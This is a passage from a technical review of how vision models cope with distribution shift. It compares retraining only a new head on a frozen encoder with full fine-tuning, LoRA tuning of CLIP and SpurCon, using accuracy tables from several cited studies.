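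| Average of the other five | CLIP | 49.5 | 62.4 | 64.6 |

Training only a new head on a frozen encoder beat full tuning by 13 points with CLIP, but by only one point with the self-supervised encoders. The second lead was small partly because CIFAR-10.1 closely resembles the original test set, which gives a frozen encoder little advantage. On the other four test sets, the new head led by 2.5 to 4.6 points. Fitting the head first and then tuning the whole model was the safest choice with both kinds of encoder.

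The quality of the pre-trained features also mattered, because changing poor features does less harm. With an older MoCo encoder that was ten points less accurate on ImageNet, full tuning reached 71% accuracy on the shifted Living-17 images, while training only a new head reached 66%.

Feature measurements support the explanation, though not strongly. On Living-17, full tuning moved the features of original images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of original images move more, but the difference here is small. Fitting the head first reduced both distances to about 0.001.

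### Adapting with a few labels from the new domain

In a cross-domain few-shot episode, the labelled support images come from the new domain, so fine-tuning on them can adapt the features to it. The main risk is then overfitting, because there are only 5 or 25 images. Fine-tuning on one image per class slightly reduced the accuracy of Galan-Cuenca and colleagues' networks even when the domain stayed the same.

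Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap*, argue that directly aligning the source and target domains overfits badly with so few images. Their method rebuilds each target image's features *T* as a weighted mixture of stored source features *C*, using ridge regression:

$$P = TC^\top (CC^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} C$$

The mixtures *P* lie between the two domains and guide small adjustments to the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's features. The reported accuracy is higher than that of earlier methods on eight cross-domain benchmarks.

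Source-free adaptation uses no source images or stored source features, only a pre-trained model and the support set. In August 2026, Liu, Deng and Shao (2026), in *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge*, tested it on BSCD-FSL with CLIP. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix *W* and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

At rank 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they have far fewer numbers to train than *W*. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a text for each class, either a short phrase containing the class name or a detailed visual description. The table gives 5-way accuracy.

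| Test images | Support images per class | Frozen, class names | Tuned, class names | Tuned, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 1 | 54.9 | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| | 5 | 54.6 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
| CropDiseases | 1 | 40.9 | 82.5 | 85.4 |
| | 5 | 40.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| ISIC | 1 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 39.3 |
| | 5 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 53.7 |
| ChestX | 1 | 21.9 | 21.5 | 21.9 |
| | 5 | 21.8 | 23.1 | 24.6 |

Tuning CLIP greatly improved accuracy on satellite and crop images. Frozen CLIP used no support images, so these gains combine the effect of using them with the effect of changing the encoder. Fitting a new head on CLIP's frozen features would separate the two, but the table doesn't include that comparison. The gains also can't be credited to self-supervision, because CLIP was trained on captions. The small ResNet-10 that Oh and colleagues trained with SimCLR on unlabelled target images had reached similar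 accuracy on both datasets.

On ChestX, tuning changed most of the predictions without making them much more accurate. With detailed descriptions, only 29% to 34% of the frozen model's correct predictions stayed correct after tuning. Tuning corrected 20% to 22% of the wrong ones, about the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. With one support image and plain class names, accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. Overfitting could explain the drop, but accuracy was so close to chance that there was little useful information to lose.

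Support labels can override misleading text. When Liu and colleagues gave every class another class's description, the tuned networks still became fairly accurate with five support images per class, except on ChestX, because tuning on the labels had reorganised the visual features around the wrong descriptions.

### Frozen embeddings and a score of zero

Another approach is to freeze a large encoder and train a small network on its output. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this with CLIP for Waterbirds and with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on medical images and captions, for chest X-rays and skin lesions. Neither encoder is purely self-supervised.

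SpurCon first estimates the spurious attribute. An expert labels ten images from each group, and every other image receives the attribute whose labelled examples have the most similar average features. The small network then learns to bring images of the same class together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \big(4\,m_1(i) + 2\,m_2(i) + m_3(i)\big)$$

For each image *i*, the terms *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ correspond to three kinds of partner image. Each term takes the logarithm of a fraction like the one in SimCLR's loss and averages it over the partners of one kind. The largest weight applies to pairs from the same patient with the same diagnosis but a different spurious attribute, such as a ruler in only one of the pictures. The middle weight applies to pairs that share the patient, diagnosis and spurious attribute, and the smallest to pairs that share only the diagnosis. On Waterbirds,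 bird species takes the place of the patient. A logistic regression then classifies the new features.

The table compares this with logistic regression on the frozen features, with and without extra weight for images from rare groups. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Dataset | Plain head | Reweighted head | SpurCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.1 / 89.0 | 79.4 / 88.6 | 87.1 / 94.5 |
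| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 35.6 / 63.9 | 71.0 / 80.0 | 73.0 / 80.7 |
| ISIC 2020 (skin lesions) | 0.0 / 98.2 | 58.6 / 74.8 | 65.0 / 80.3 |

Reweighting the head alone produced most of the worst-group gain on all three datasets. SpurCon added another 2.0 to 7.7 points, though on Waterbirds it also used species labels, which are more detailed than the class labels.

The plain head's score of zero on ISIC 2020 may have nothing to do with the rulers. Its average accuracy was 98.2%, which is also the share of test images that show benign lesions, so a classifier that called every lesion benign would get the same two scores. The plain head also ranked malignant lesions above benign ones slightly more reliably than SpurCon did, so its features clearly contained information about malignancy. Lowering the probability threshold for calling a lesion malignant would have raised the zero without any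 retraining. The smallest group has only 27 test images, so its measured accuracy is imprecise.

Nadir and colleagues also report much lower worst-group accuracy for last-layer retraining, including 26.9% on ISIC 2020. They ran it on a ResNet-50 with estimated attribute labels, so the difference may come from the encoder or the labels.

### The labels each repair needs

| Repair | Labels |
|---|---|
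| New head on balanced images | Class and spurious attribute for held-out images, with enough from the rarest group |
| Group DRO | Class and spurious attribute for every training image |
| New head, then whole network | Class only, for images from the original distribution |
| Few-shot tuning of CLIP | Class only, for 5 or 25 images from the new domain, plus class names or descriptions |
| SpurCon | Class for every training image, spurious attribute for 40 images, and patient or species identity |

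A balanced sample can require many labels when one group is rare. CelebA's held-out set has 19,867 faces but only 182 blond men, so getting a balanced sample of 728, with 182 from each of four groups, would mean labelling about 20,000 faces. A hospital may have no examples of the group it needs, such as malignant lesions beside coloured patches.

### Which losses remain?

The clearest case of missing features comes from a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the photographs show cars and trucks. When the digit predicted the class perfectly in training, Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the photograph's class well from a supervised encoder, even with a head trained on balanced data. When 1% of the encoder's training examples were counterexamples, they recovered it almost completely. Shi and colleagues' supervised encoder had failed in the same way, but their contrastive encoders had not.

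On FMoW's satellite images, a new head raised accuracy in the worst region from 31.4% to 41.6%. Part of this gain came from adapting to later years, because the held-out and test images are more recent than the training images. The best encoder that Izmailov and colleagues tried reached 50.6%. Many of the remaining errors may reflect difficult images rather than the shift, since a network trained on a mixture of old and new data reached only 48.6% in *WILDS*. But training choices can remove useful features. When Izmailov and colleagues trained the encoder on blended pairs of images, a new head reached only 30%.

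Performance on chest X-rays improved even less. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and many of the sick patients had already been treated with a chest drain. The score for the harder group rose from 68.8 to 71.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 means ranking every sick patient above every healthy one. The data contained no healthy patients with drains, so Izmailov and colleagues couldn't build a balanced sample to teach the head to ignore the drains.

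Refitting only the head also has a limited effect on a network's preference for texture. When shape and texture conflicted, an ImageNet ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its head on ImageNet pictures whose textures had been replaced, which raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4% but lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 16 points. With a mixture of ordinary and altered pictures, refitting the head gave nearly all the gain of full training on renditions (27.2% accuracy against 27.6%), but only 0.9 points on corrupted images, where full training gained 5.9.
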